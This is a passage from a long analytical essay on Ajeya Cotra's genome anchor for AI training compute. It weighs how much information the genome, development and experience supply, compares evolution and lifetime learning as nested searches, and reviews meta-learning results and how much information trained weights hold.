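A commenter on Cotra's draft objected that a genome is useless without the rest of the organism's biology. Even if we had a small dinosaur's DNA, we probably couldn't grow the animal in an ostrich, because DNA works only with the right cells and hormones. But the same commenter pointed out that one type of womb can produce every variant in a species' gene pool, which suggests that the vast majority of the information is in the genome.

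One reply to this in the discussion was that most of the information might be the same for all humans. That seems right, because variation between people can only show where their differences come from. Most DNA is also the same in everyone, and it still matters.

A better argument is that the womb has no apparent way to supply wiring instructions, such as which two brain regions a bundle of nerve fibres should connect. Some very premature babies also turn out neurologically normal, so the womb can't be contributing anything essential in the last 10 to 15 weeks of pregnancy, though it might earlier.

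Description length makes the disagreement more exact. Let L(X | Y) be the number of bits in the shortest available code for X when the reader already has Y. Let G be the genome, M the machinery that reads it, and B the general plan of the resulting brain. Ignoring a small overhead for joining codes together,

L(B | M) ≤ L(G | M) ≤ 6e9 bits

L(B) ≤ L(M) + L(G | M)

The genome anchor counts only L(G | M), which is the right quantity for a search among genomes. The learning bound depends on the number of candidates, and with M fixed there are at most 2^(6e9) genomes, however complicated M is. If M took ten times as many bits as the genome, a full description of the brain's plan could be eleven times as long, but the search would need no extra examples.

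M also had to evolve, but it did so largely through changes to the same DNA. In their 2024 paper *The Genomic Code*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney point out that the egg's proteins and the packaging of its chromosomes set the starting conditions for development, but that the previous generation's genome directed both. The mother's genome also guides the growth of her womb. Much of the information in M is therefore already in the DNA sequence. The count misses only what passes from egg to egg without being written in DNA, and Mitchell and Cheney give no figure for that.

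### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The first half, the encoder, turns a picture of a horse into a short list of numbers called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, expands the list back into a picture. After training on many horses, the decoder can also turn new lists into pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

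DNA directly encodes only how strongly molecules bind to one another. Those affinities influence which genes are active in which cells, which steers development towards some outcomes and away from others. The genome is therefore unlike a blueprint, where each part corresponds to a part of the building. The neuroscientist Romain Brette likewise argues that the genome contains no map of the brain, even at the level of brain areas. A mutation might make the brain larger or change how it folds, Brette writes in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), but it doesn't add a synapse between two chosen neurons.

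The analogy suggests a possible gap in the genome anchor. An autoencoder might have a hundred latent variables and a decoder with millions of parameters. Training has to set those parameters too, so counting only the latent variables would badly underestimate the work. The gap is smaller in organisms because genes specify the proteins that do the decoding. An embryo builds its own decoder as it grows and rebuilds it for each new type of cell. The genome doesn't have to encode the physics of protein folding, cell adhesion or membrane tension.

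Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) puts more weight on context. A gene's activity depends on how the surrounding DNA is folded, which proteins are present and what signals arrive from other cells. The article concludes that the genome isn't a program or an algorithm, but it also notes that the genome produces the molecules that regulate it. Dependence on context therefore doesn't show that much of the information comes from outside the DNA.

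An AI designer can leave out some of this machinery, such as the chemistry that keeps cells alive, but still has to supply a program that turns the numbers into a network. In research on artificial life, which uses simulated organisms, experimenters usually write the growth rules by hand and then search for good genomes. Mitchell and Cheney add that such organisms need a virtual physics to grow in.

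A hand-written decoder of a few thousand lines would add almost nothing to the count, if anyone could write a suitable one. If the designer had to train the decoder, its parameters would count too. Under Cotra's scaling rule, a decoder with as many parameters as the artificial genome would raise the training compute by a factor of 1.7, and one with a hundred times as many would raise it by a factor of 40.

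### Why growth has to run

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, argues in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* that nobody can read the adult brain from the genome. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) explains his reasoning. At each step of growth, active parts of the genome make products that change which parts become active next. Some steps are possible only once, in the state that earlier steps created. Getting the result requires running the whole process, which takes time and energy, according to Princeton University Press' description of the book.

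One of Hiesinger's examples is Rule 110, a program that acts on a row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Those three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the entire rule. Yet with the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no general shortcut can predict everything it will do.

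Hiesinger uses this to argue against AI researchers who think that a gigabyte of genome is far too little to matter and that the brain must learn everything. He says that growth can produce much more information from that gigabyte. This is wrong as a claim about description length. The eight-bit rule, the starting row and the number of steps completely describe even the millionth row, so deterministic growth adds computation without adding bits. But he is right, as Zador also argued, that a small genome can give a brain a lot of useful structure before it learns anything.

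The genome anchor's formula leaves out the computation needed to grow the network, but this may not matter much. A typical data point takes about 1.7e24 FLOP. Growing a network with 1e15 connections would take the same amount if each connection required 1.7 billion FLOP. Simple growth rules would need far less than that, but simulating every molecule in an embryo would need far more.

The effect on the search is more worrying. If the designer can only find out what a change to the genome does by growing a new brain, they have to rely on something like evolution's trial and error. Gradient descent works on ordinary networks because a small change to a parameter usually has a small effect that the computer can calculate. But changing one of Rule 110's eight bits produces a different rule, whose patterns may look nothing like the old ones.

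Real genomes seem to behave better than that. Mitchell and Cheney note that development tolerates many mutations, and that breeders can shift one trait without shifting the average of all the others. A designer would want a growth process with these properties. Even then, calculating a useful gradient through many growth steps could be difficult.

Hiesinger also makes a stronger claim, that growth with no shortcuts is the only known way to get human intelligence. According to the podcast notes in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he contrasts brains, which have vast amounts of information from the start, with deep learning networks, which begin with very little. But his claim is only about human intelligence, and a transformative model doesn't need a human mind. He told TechTalks that "human-level intelligence" made little sense as a target, and that he expected AI built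 for particular tasks to keep succeeding. He also conceded that nobody had yet shown that evolving and growing networks could achieve anything deep learning couldn't.

### Genetically identical brains differ

Growth is partly random, so the same genome never produces exactly the same brain twice. *Beyond Molecular Codes* (Hassan and Hiesinger, 2015) compares this to grafting two branches from one apple tree onto different roots. The new trees are genetically identical but branch differently. No two Purkinje cells, large neurons with elaborate branches, look exactly alike either.

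Development also uses randomness. A neuron in a fly has to recognise its own branches to avoid connecting them to one another. One fly gene can make thousands of versions of a surface protein, and each neuron picks some of them at random. Its branches all carry the same versions and repel each other, while a neighbour almost certainly carries different ones. Hassan and Hiesinger liken this to garage door openers with random codes. The genome only has to provide enough codes to make a match unlikely, rather than assign one to each neuron.

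Simple rules can also produce precise wiring. In the fly's visual system, about 5,000 growing nerve fibres find their targets at the same time with almost no errors, and a computer model reproduced the pattern with three rules. In young ferrets, random waves of activity sweep across the retina before it can respond to light, and they help sort connections into orderly layers deeper in the brain. Hassan and Hiesinger count this process as genetically encoded because, although it resembles learning from experience, the outside world supplies none of the information.

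Fully describing one particular brain, including its random details, would take far more bits than its genome contains. But evolution didn't have to select those details, because a brain with different ones would work about as well, so a designer can produce them with a random number generator.

Randomness makes the search harder. If one genome produces better and worse learners by luck, it takes more trials to tell whether a change to the genome was an improvement. In Cotra's terms, this would lengthen the effective horizon, unless the designer used the same random numbers when comparing two versions.

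### Twenty years of sensory input

Estimates of how much information people gain from experience depend greatly on where it is measured. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put sensory input at about 1e9 bits per second and behavioural throughput at about 10 bits per second. The table multiplies each of these rates, and some others from the paper, by 20 years (6.3e8 seconds), with no allowance for sleep.

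| What is measured | Bits per second | Bytes in 20 years | Multiple of 750 million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensing cone cells of one eye, rounded | 1e9 | 7.9e16 | 100 million |
| One optic nerve, at most | 1e8 | 7.9e15 | 10 million |
| Reading English, highest estimate | 45 | 3.5e9 | 4.7 |
| Typical behaviour, such as typing | 10 | 7.9e8 | 1.05 |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 3.9e8 | 0.5 |

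At 10 bits per second, 20 years of experience provides almost exactly as much information as the genome contains. The match is a coincidence, since it depends on choosing 20 years.

The first figure measures how much the cells can transmit. One cone can send about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the behavioural figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. An expert typist produces about ten characters per second, which is only about 10 bits because English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Similarly, an image-recognition network may receive a picture of 1.2 million bits and assign it to one of 1,000 categories, a choice that carries about 10 bits.

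Neither total belongs in the genome anchor's parameter count, because Cotra's formula accounts for experience separately. But the totals affect how much a finished learner has to store, which matters for the architecture reading because a network with 750 million parameters would still need somewhere to keep what it learned during its lifetime.

Most sensory input must be redundant or lost, so the raw input can't be the right measure of what experience adds to the genome. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold at most 5e14 bits, or about 6e13 bytes, which is less than a thousandth of what one eye's cones can send in 20 years. They instead assume that a person absorbs information as fast as a champion memoriser, without sleeping, for 100 years. That comes to less than 4 billion bytes, about five times the genome's capacity.

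The lower figure is a better guide to how many facts a person can deliberately remember, but it isn't a safe upper limit on everything the brain learns. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks and memories convincing. The brain might also learn by predicting its next sensory input, in which case it could learn from details that never affect behaviour.

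Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning stores very little. In one set of experiments, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed kittens' visual wiring so that they saw only edges within a 40-degree range, instead of edges at every angle. Recording that change takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics apply across the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each spot.

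This works for simple statistics such as the angles of edges, but it is much less convincing for learning to recognise thousands of faces, objects and words, which have more complicated patterns. The typing example has a similar weakness. English takes about one bit per character for someone who already knows it, but up to 4.8 bits for someone who knows nothing about it, since each character could be any of 26 letters or a space. Much of that difference is what a learner has to acquire.

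Other people supply some of the most useful information, and bits are a poor measure of its value. If a child listened to speech for four hours a day at Zheng and Meister's rate of 13 bits per second, 20 years would provide about 170 million bytes, less than a quarter of the genome's capacity. But a mathematical proof that took centuries to find may take only a few thousand bytes to pass on. Even with a human genome, people have learned to do modern jobs only in societies that taught them how. This need for teaching is less of a problem for an AI designer, who can train a model on what people have already written.

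### Learned concepts

If the brain learns so much from experience, the genome may have little control over what it learns. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, makes this argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He thinks the cortex probably starts out with random connections, so a concept such as death could be encoded in different neurons in different people. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. The same would apply to circuits that detect thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status.

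Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive in predictable places. Turner accepts that the genome could specify a detector for cute faces, connected to the output of the retina, that triggers a reward. He also considers whether concepts settle in roughly the same places in everyone. But people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, and they presumably still care about other people. Hassan and Hiesinger cite a case of similar flexibility, in which a child born without a right hemisphere developed both visual fields in the left one and had near-normal vision.

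Turner concludes that the genome specifies comparatively simple things, such as the learning architecture, the reward system and settings for different brain regions. Like Baum and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he compares the genome to source code. Turner first put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events at 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after a conversation and lowered it to 3 percent after reading about instinct. He was influenced partly by research that traced the supposedly innate pecking of newborn chicks to movements they had developed inside the egg.

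Critics suggest ways around the problem. One commenter suggests that the genome could encode a few compressed examples of trees, which the finished brain could use to find whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. The genome could then specify a concept without encoding its location, but nobody has shown that brains do anything similar. A later review of the essay says that circuits for fear and other bodily responses evolved before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concept of a dangerous person becomes tied to the older fear circuits. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but knew of no evidence that it gave the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

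Another response, *The heritability of human values*, uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner's wider theory of how values develop. Heritable differences in values don't necessarily contradict his argument about the genome, because genes could affect values indirectly by changing how strongly people respond to rewards or how quickly they learn.

If Turner is right, the genome mostly contributes what Zador called scaffolding for learning, which is consistent with the genome anchor. But 750 million bytes may then be far too many. A commenter quoted in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's built-in reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. At Kurzweil's conversion of 25 bytes per line, 5,000 lines would be 125,000 bytes. Using that as the parameter count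 would reduce Cotra's estimate about a thousandfold, to 3e30 FLOP, though the reward circuitry is only one part of the learner.

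## Evolution and lifetime learning as two nested searches

If the genome mostly sets up a learner, then evolution searched for a good learner over many generations, and each animal searches for useful knowledge during its own life. Machine-learning researchers also build nested searches, in which an outer loop adjusts a learner and an inner loop trains it. Whether the genome anchor makes sense depends largely on whether a normal training run corresponds to the outer loop or the inner one.

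### A worked example

Imagine a program that has to find an unknown number. At each step it finds out how far off its current guess is and moves a fixed fraction of the way to the target. It gets five steps. How close it ends up depends on two settings, the first guess and the fraction. An outer loop could adjust them like this:

1. In run 1, the target is 10, the first guess is 0 and the fraction is 0.2. Each step leaves 80 percent of the distance, so the final guess is 10 × 0.8^5, or about 3.3, away from the target.
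2. In run 2, the outer loop raises the fraction to 0.4. The final guess is 10 × 0.6^5, or about 0.78, away, so the outer loop keeps the change.
3. Runs 3 and 4 have a new target, 12. Starting from 0, the program ends up 0.93 away. Starting from 8, it ends up 0.31 away, so the outer loop keeps 8 as the first guess.

The inner loop took 20 steps, but the outer loop got only four results. The outer loop discarded the final guess after every run and kept only the two settings.

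Researchers call this kind of nested search meta-learning, or learning to learn. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer defines the inner loop as the updates within one training run. The outer loop is a whole run, followed by a reset and a change to the starting parameters, the learning rule or both.

An outer loop can score a run by its final result, like an exam, or by adding up the results at every step, like coursework. In Grimmer's model, evolution uses the second kind of score, because a young animal that fails at something may die before it gets better. If p1 is the chance of surviving the first dangerous task, p2 the second and so on, then

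log(chance of surviving childhood) = log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN

Suppose there are ten such tasks. An animal with a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the first five and a 99 percent chance of surviving each of the last five has a 56 percent chance of growing up. An animal with an 80 percent chance on each of the first five has only a 33 percent chance of growing up, even if it ends up more skilled and is certain to survive the last five. Some of the genome may therefore be there to keep animals alive while they learn, and a model in training doesn't need that part.

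### How the genome anchor uses the two loops

Cotra notes that people learn much faster than machines. Professional Dota players train for a few years, whereas OpenAI's Dota system practised for 7,000 subjective years. She suggests that the learning rule causes this difference. SGD applies the same kind of update to every example, while people can reason about what an example means and change their minds accordingly. She therefore expects a transformative model to have its own internal way of learning, which SGD would find as the outer loop. In animals, evolution was the outer loop. She thinks it tuned the brain's architecture, motivation and attention, its development in childhood, and the rules by which synapses change.

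Based on this comparison, the genome anchor treats the genome's bytes as the parameters that the outer loop sets, one lifetime as one data point, and the length of a generation as the effective horizon. In the number-guessing example, the parameter count would be two and the horizon five steps.

Cotra thinks natural selection worked on learning for hundreds of millions of generations, which would include far more lifetimes than the anchor requires. For example, 300 million generations of 10,000 animals each would be 3 trillion lifetimes, about 140 times the 2.1e10 data points her formula gives.

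Cotra saw the poor record of meta-learning up to 2020 as evidence against the hypothesis. She estimated that it would cost about $200 million to train a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. But a mouse genome is about as long as a human one. If training only had to set that many parameters, with one hour-long data point for each, it would take 2.7e23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million. Nobody had produced such a model, despite various attempts. But she thought those attempts might have failed partly because their horizons were too short, in which case they are weak evidence about what longer training could do.

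### Rival mappings

Steven Byrnes draws the analogy differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train an AI, lifetime learning to the training, and an adult's thinking to the behaviour of the trained model. Under this analogy, the parameters correspond to synapses, and the genome corresponds to the architecture, the learning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. A lifetime is a complete training run, rather than a single data point as in the genome anchor.

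Byrnes prefers this mapping because a person acquires almost all their knowledge during one lifetime of about a billion seconds, just as a typical network acquires almost all of its knowledge during one training run, which consists of a huge number of short episodes. The genome anchor instead matches a human lifetime to one of those episodes, such as a single game, in which a typical network learns very little.

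He guesses that developers would need 10 to 100 complete training runs to get the settings right. He admits the figure isn't based on anything in particular, and suggests looking at how often developers have to change their settings and retrain. The largest projects may need very few full-size runs. He believes OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after finding good settings on smaller models.

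At 1e24 FLOP per lifetime, 10 to 100 runs would take 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. That is less than the estimated 5e26 for Grok 4, so on this mapping computation is no longer the obstacle. Developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and the estimate leaves out the work of inventing one. If each run instead took 1e27 FLOP, the initial median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, the total would be 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP. That is still at least 30,000 times less than the genome anchor's median.

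A third mapping uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can adapt without changing its weights. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes networks that repeatedly choose among four options with changing payoffs. The outer loop trains the weights on many versions of the task. During testing the weights stay fixed, and the network learns which options are paying off through changes in its state alone. The weights could correspond to the genome and the state to the synapses. Training would take about as much computation as the genome anchor estimates, because the parameter count and the horizon would be the same.

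Byrnes considered this mapping and pointed out that ordinary recurrent networks usually have more weights than state values. If each of n units connects to every other, the network has n state values and about n² weights. Such a network with 7.5e8 weights would have only about 27,000 state values, compared with at least 1e14 synapses in a brain. The architecture reading of the genome anchor therefore requires a very different network, in which each weight controls a huge number of state values.

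*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) describes evolution as a single learning process in which the regulatory connections between genes are the parameters, past environments are the training data, and selection is the training process. Frank notes that neural networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their data often handle new inputs better than smaller networks, and argues that the same should apply to organisms with more regulatory connections. This counts against Zador's idea that a small genome helps by forcing evolution to find general rules. But Frank offers predictions, such as that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, rather than new data. The connections also have to fit in the genome, so the argument doesn't raise the limit on how much information the genome can hold.

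The table compares these mappings with Cotra's long-horizon neural network.

| Mapping | Genome corresponds to | Synapses correspond to | One lifetime corresponds to | Training consists of | Rough compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor | Parameters, one per byte | Whatever the model changes as it learns | One data point | Billions of episodes lasting years | 3e33 |
| Long-horizon neural network | Nothing directly | Parameters | One data point, at the long end | Hundreds of trillions of episodes lasting days to decades | 1e38 |
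| Byrnes | Architecture, learning algorithm and settings | Parameters | One complete training run | 10 to 100 runs, with engineers revising the code in between | 1e25 to 1e26 |
| Recurrent network | Weights | Internal state | One episode with fixed weights | Billions of episodes lasting years | 3e33 |
| Frank | Regulatory connections as parameters | Nothing | Part of the training data | Selection across past environments | No estimate |

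The long-horizon neural network anchor requires so much training compute because it matches parameters to synapses, as Byrnes does, but still counts up to a lifetime of experience as one data point. Byrnes's objection therefore applies to it even more strongly than to the genome anchor.

### Whether engineers would write the learning algorithm

Byrnes expects developers to use outer loops, but only to tune a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote and understand. He doubts that an outer loop will produce most of the design, as evolution did for the brain.

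He argues that automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, which run in milliseconds and have to capture thousands of details about what things look like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again. People invented all the well-known ones. Similarly, engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of simulated fliers.

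Time is also an obstacle, because Byrnes expects an early human-level learner to need at least weeks or months to build up an understanding of the world from scratch. If each run took a month, an outer loop could make only 120 successive changes in ten years, however many runs it carried out in parallel. Byrnes thinks the outer loop would gain only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings but not to invent an algorithm. If each run took five hours, in line with the speed Cotra imagines, ten years would allow about 17,500 successive changes. The argument is therefore weaker if hardware can run a learner faster.

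Cotra has a different reason for expecting an outer loop to find the learning algorithm. People had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more sample-efficient (able to learn from fewer examples), so she thought researchers were unlikely to be able to write by hand an algorithm that learned about as efficiently as a person. Byrnes replies to a similar objection that good learning algorithms take time to invent. GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had yet invented its architecture, the transformer, and he expects more inventions of that kind.

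Both arguments extrapolate from the past. Cotra's evidence is about how many examples learning takes, which is the right measure if a transformative model must learn new jobs as quickly as people do. The transformer let developers make much better use of large amounts of data, but GPT-3 still read far more than any person could. Byrnes's example therefore shows that people can invent better learning algorithms, but not that they can invent ones that learn from as few examples as people do, which is Cotra's concern.

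One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than aircraft design ever did, so the history of other technologies may be a poor guide. Others argued that GPT-3 had already learned how to learn, because it can work out a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights, using a procedure nobody wrote. Byrnes accepts that this is learning of a sort, but doubts that it can build up knowledge indefinitely unless training continues.

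Another critic cited research on evolving learning algorithms, including a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that found temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program improves its predictions by comparing them with its own later predictions. Byrnes replied that people had written most of the algorithm and had made sure the search could find this method. By his calculation, the search itself supplied at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes. He also guessed that specifying how the regions of the neocortex connect, and how their settings differ, would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits. If he is right, an outer loop would have much less to find than the genome anchor's 750 million bytes.

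Byrnes also argues that an algorithm hidden inside a network would run more slowly, possibly by several orders of magnitude. For example, a network would have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, although the chip has much faster ways of sorting. A commenter expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold for almost any useful algorithm. According to another comment, slow progress in meta-learning is only modest evidence against a fully automated search, which might take 1e33 operations instead of 1e28. The higher figure is close to the genome anchor's median, although the commenter didn't derive it from the genome.

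Grimmer disagrees with Byrnes on principle, citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. Grimmer thinks writing SGD by hand is the same mistake as writing grammar rules by hand. Byrnes reads the essay as a warning against hand-coding facts about the world, and notes that all its successful examples are learning algorithms written by people. The essay therefore doesn't settle whether a search can find better learning algorithms.

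### Survival and gradients

An outer loop whose only feedback is whether each learner survived gains at most one bit of information per lifetime on average, although recombination lets a whole population gain information faster. A gradient, by contrast, gives a direction of improvement for every parameter. A developer could find the same directions by changing one parameter at a time and running a new lifetime for each change, but that would take 750 million extra lifetimes. Calculating the gradient takes only about twice as much computation as the original lifetime, provided the computer can trace the effects of each parameter.

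Evolution also follows a gradient, on average. Grimmer shows that in his model a line of descent climbs towards higher fitness in the same way as SGD with added noise. The noise can be far larger than the signal. Suppose a mutation raises or lowers a trait by 0.1 with equal probability, and animals with the higher value leave 1.02 offspring for every 0.98 left by the others. Selection then shifts the average by 0.002, a fiftieth of the size of a mutation. In a random sample of 2,500 offspring, the typical error in the average would be as large as this shift.

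Gradients lose much of this advantage if the only feedback in a five-year episode is a score at the end. In many environments, the computer can't trace how an action changed the score. It can only make all the actions in a successful episode more likely, including the useless ones. The update still changes 750 million parameters, but all the changes depend on a single score.

The same difference makes it misleading to compare evolution's experience with a network's training data by volume. Grimmer estimates that a line of descent lasting 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words, at 20,000 words per person per day, and notes that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are on a similar scale. But GPT-3 received feedback on its prediction of each token. The human line would have had only about 4,000 generations, at 25 years each, and selection acted on whether people survived and had children,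 not on each word they heard.

### What outer loops have found

Learning can make an evolutionary search easier even if animals don't pass on what they learn. An animal whose genes are nearly right can learn the rest, so selection can favour it before evolution has found a complete solution. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after one of three scientists who proposed it independently in 1896 and 1897. Grimmer credits a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan with introducing it to computer science.

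Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) arrangements was useful, and a nearly correct arrangement was no better than any other wrong one, so a purely genetic search would have had nothing to guide it. But each gene could fix its connection as present or absent, or leave it open, and each organism could make 1,000 random guesses at its open connections.

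If an organism has ten open connections, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ten fixed ones are all correct. If they are, the organism has a better than even chance of finding the other ten within 1,000 guesses. Organisms that found the solution sooner had more offspring, so correct genes spread through the population. Many connections stayed open, since fixing the last few saved little time. For the genome anchor, this supports the idea that evolution can leave some of the search to learning. But the simulation used a single fixed problem, so it couldn't show whether evolution would produce a learner that could handle new ones.

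A more recent experiment combined evolution with gradient descent. The genome was the network's full set of starting weights. In each generation, gradient descent trained every network for a while, and the networks that did best after training became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' weights from before training, with small random changes, so nothing the parents had learned passed directly to them.

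After 2,000 generations on a pole-balancing task, the evolved starting networks were no better than untrained ones. They kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of 1,000, compared with about 7 for untrained networks. But on a task of matching plants and animals with their attributes, 4,000 generations of evolution reduced the training needed to reach over 99 percent accuracy from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

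That is a large saving for each network, but the search itself took 40 million passes, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each over 4,000 generations. Developers would have to train about 28,000 more networks to save as many passes as the search used. The networks were also tested on the same task they had evolved on, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. And because the genome contained every starting weight, the experiment didn't test whether a small genome could set up a large learner.

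DeepMind's work on rules for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is a better test of whether an outer loop can find something general. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with very little built-in structure had not succeeded, so the researchers searched for one missing part of a known family of algorithms. They then studied what the search had found and wrote a new formula based on it. This fits Byrnes's prediction that people would supply most of the design and understand the result.

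*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) gave the search much more freedom. It replaced the hand-written formula for updating an agent, the program that learns to act, with a neural network called a meta-network. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Agents also make extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the search can find uses for them. The meta-network starts out random. The outer loop trains hundreds of agents in different environments, measures how well they do, and calculates how to change the meta-network so that future agents learn better.

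The first version of the rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then used it to train new agents in two sets of environments that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For a second version, Disco103, they added those environments to the search, and they tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that searching with more varied environments made the rules stronger. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards.

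These results weaken Byrnes's claim that an outer loop can only tune a few settings. The search found a learning rule that people hadn't written and that worked in unfamiliar environments. His argument about information doesn't apply to this search, because it used gradients instead of a single score for each run. But people still designed the agents, the meta-network and the outer loop. A learning rule can also beat other reinforcement learning methods without learning as efficiently as a person, the ability that Cotra expects to require long horizons.

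The discovered rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the agents used in the search. The genome anchor assumes that each data point has to last as long as an animal generation, but if a rule found in short runs still works in long ones, a developer wouldn't need to run a complete lifetime to test each change. Shortening the typical data point from five years to one day would reduce the genome anchor's median about 2,000-fold, to 1.5e30 FLOP, without changing its parameter count. DeepMind's experiments involved video games, so they can't show whether a rule would transfer from a day's experience to several years of learning a job.

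## How much information trained weights hold

An outer loop that finds a learning rule has to store it in parameters, as DeepMind's search did in the weights of its meta-network. The genome anchor allows one parameter for each byte of the genome, which would be right if every trained parameter held eight bits. Whether it does depends on how we measure the information. Storage precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Memorisation capacity is the maximum amount of arbitrary information that training can put into a network. Description length is the length of the shortest available code that reproduces the network, as it is for a genome. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of independent directions in which the parameters can vary with training still working.

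### Storage precision

Computers usually store parameters as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers during training. At 16 bits each, 750 million parameters take up 1.5 billion bytes, about twice the storage capacity of the human genome.

Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer possible values. An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values and a 4-bit parameter can take 16. If the values were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding to 4 bits would change a parameter of 0.30 to 0.33, while rounding to 8 bits would change it by at most 0.004. Better methods account for how much each rounding error affects the network's output. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of them reach 4 bits or fewer per parameter with only a minor loss in performance. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions language models that remain largely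 useful at fewer than 2 bits per parameter.

Rounding a network's weights seems to lose more information when the network is closer to its capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on facts until they held about 2 bits per parameter, then rounded the weights (quantisation). Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used one software package and suggest that quantising during training might work better. Ordinary language models probably tolerate rounding to 4 bits because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, developers typically train them far short of their capacity.

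Cotra's one byte per parameter is therefore a realistic storage format. But a network with random parameters takes up as much space as a trained one, so file size doesn't measure how much a network has learned.

### Memorisation capacity

To measure a network's capacity, researchers need data that contain a known amount of information and no patterns that would let the network compress the data.

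Allen-Zhu and Li used a program to write short English biographies of invented people. Each person had a name drawn from 160 million possibilities and a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Apart from the name, these facts take 47.6 bits per person. The researchers then trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times.

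The researchers calculated how much each model had learned from its predictions of the facts, ignoring the rest of the text. For example, each person's birth city was one of 200. A model that gives every city equal probability has learned nothing about where someone was born. A model that always gives the right city a probability of 1 has learned log2(200), or 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has learned 6.6 bits.

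For 10 million people, recording which names were in use adds about 4 bits per person, bringing the whole dataset to about 516 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li compared many combinations of model and dataset to find how many bits a parameter could hold. When the dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. With larger datasets, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the 516 million bits takes about 260 million parameters. LLaMA and Mistral, two other common model designs, reached about the same limit.

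Training conditions mattered more than the model's design. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Capacity for the useful facts fell by up to another factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text described people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies reduced that loss to a factor of two.

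Morris and colleagues used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string contained 704. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps, then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the trained model's predictions. They counted the reduction from 704 bits per string as the amount the model had memorised.

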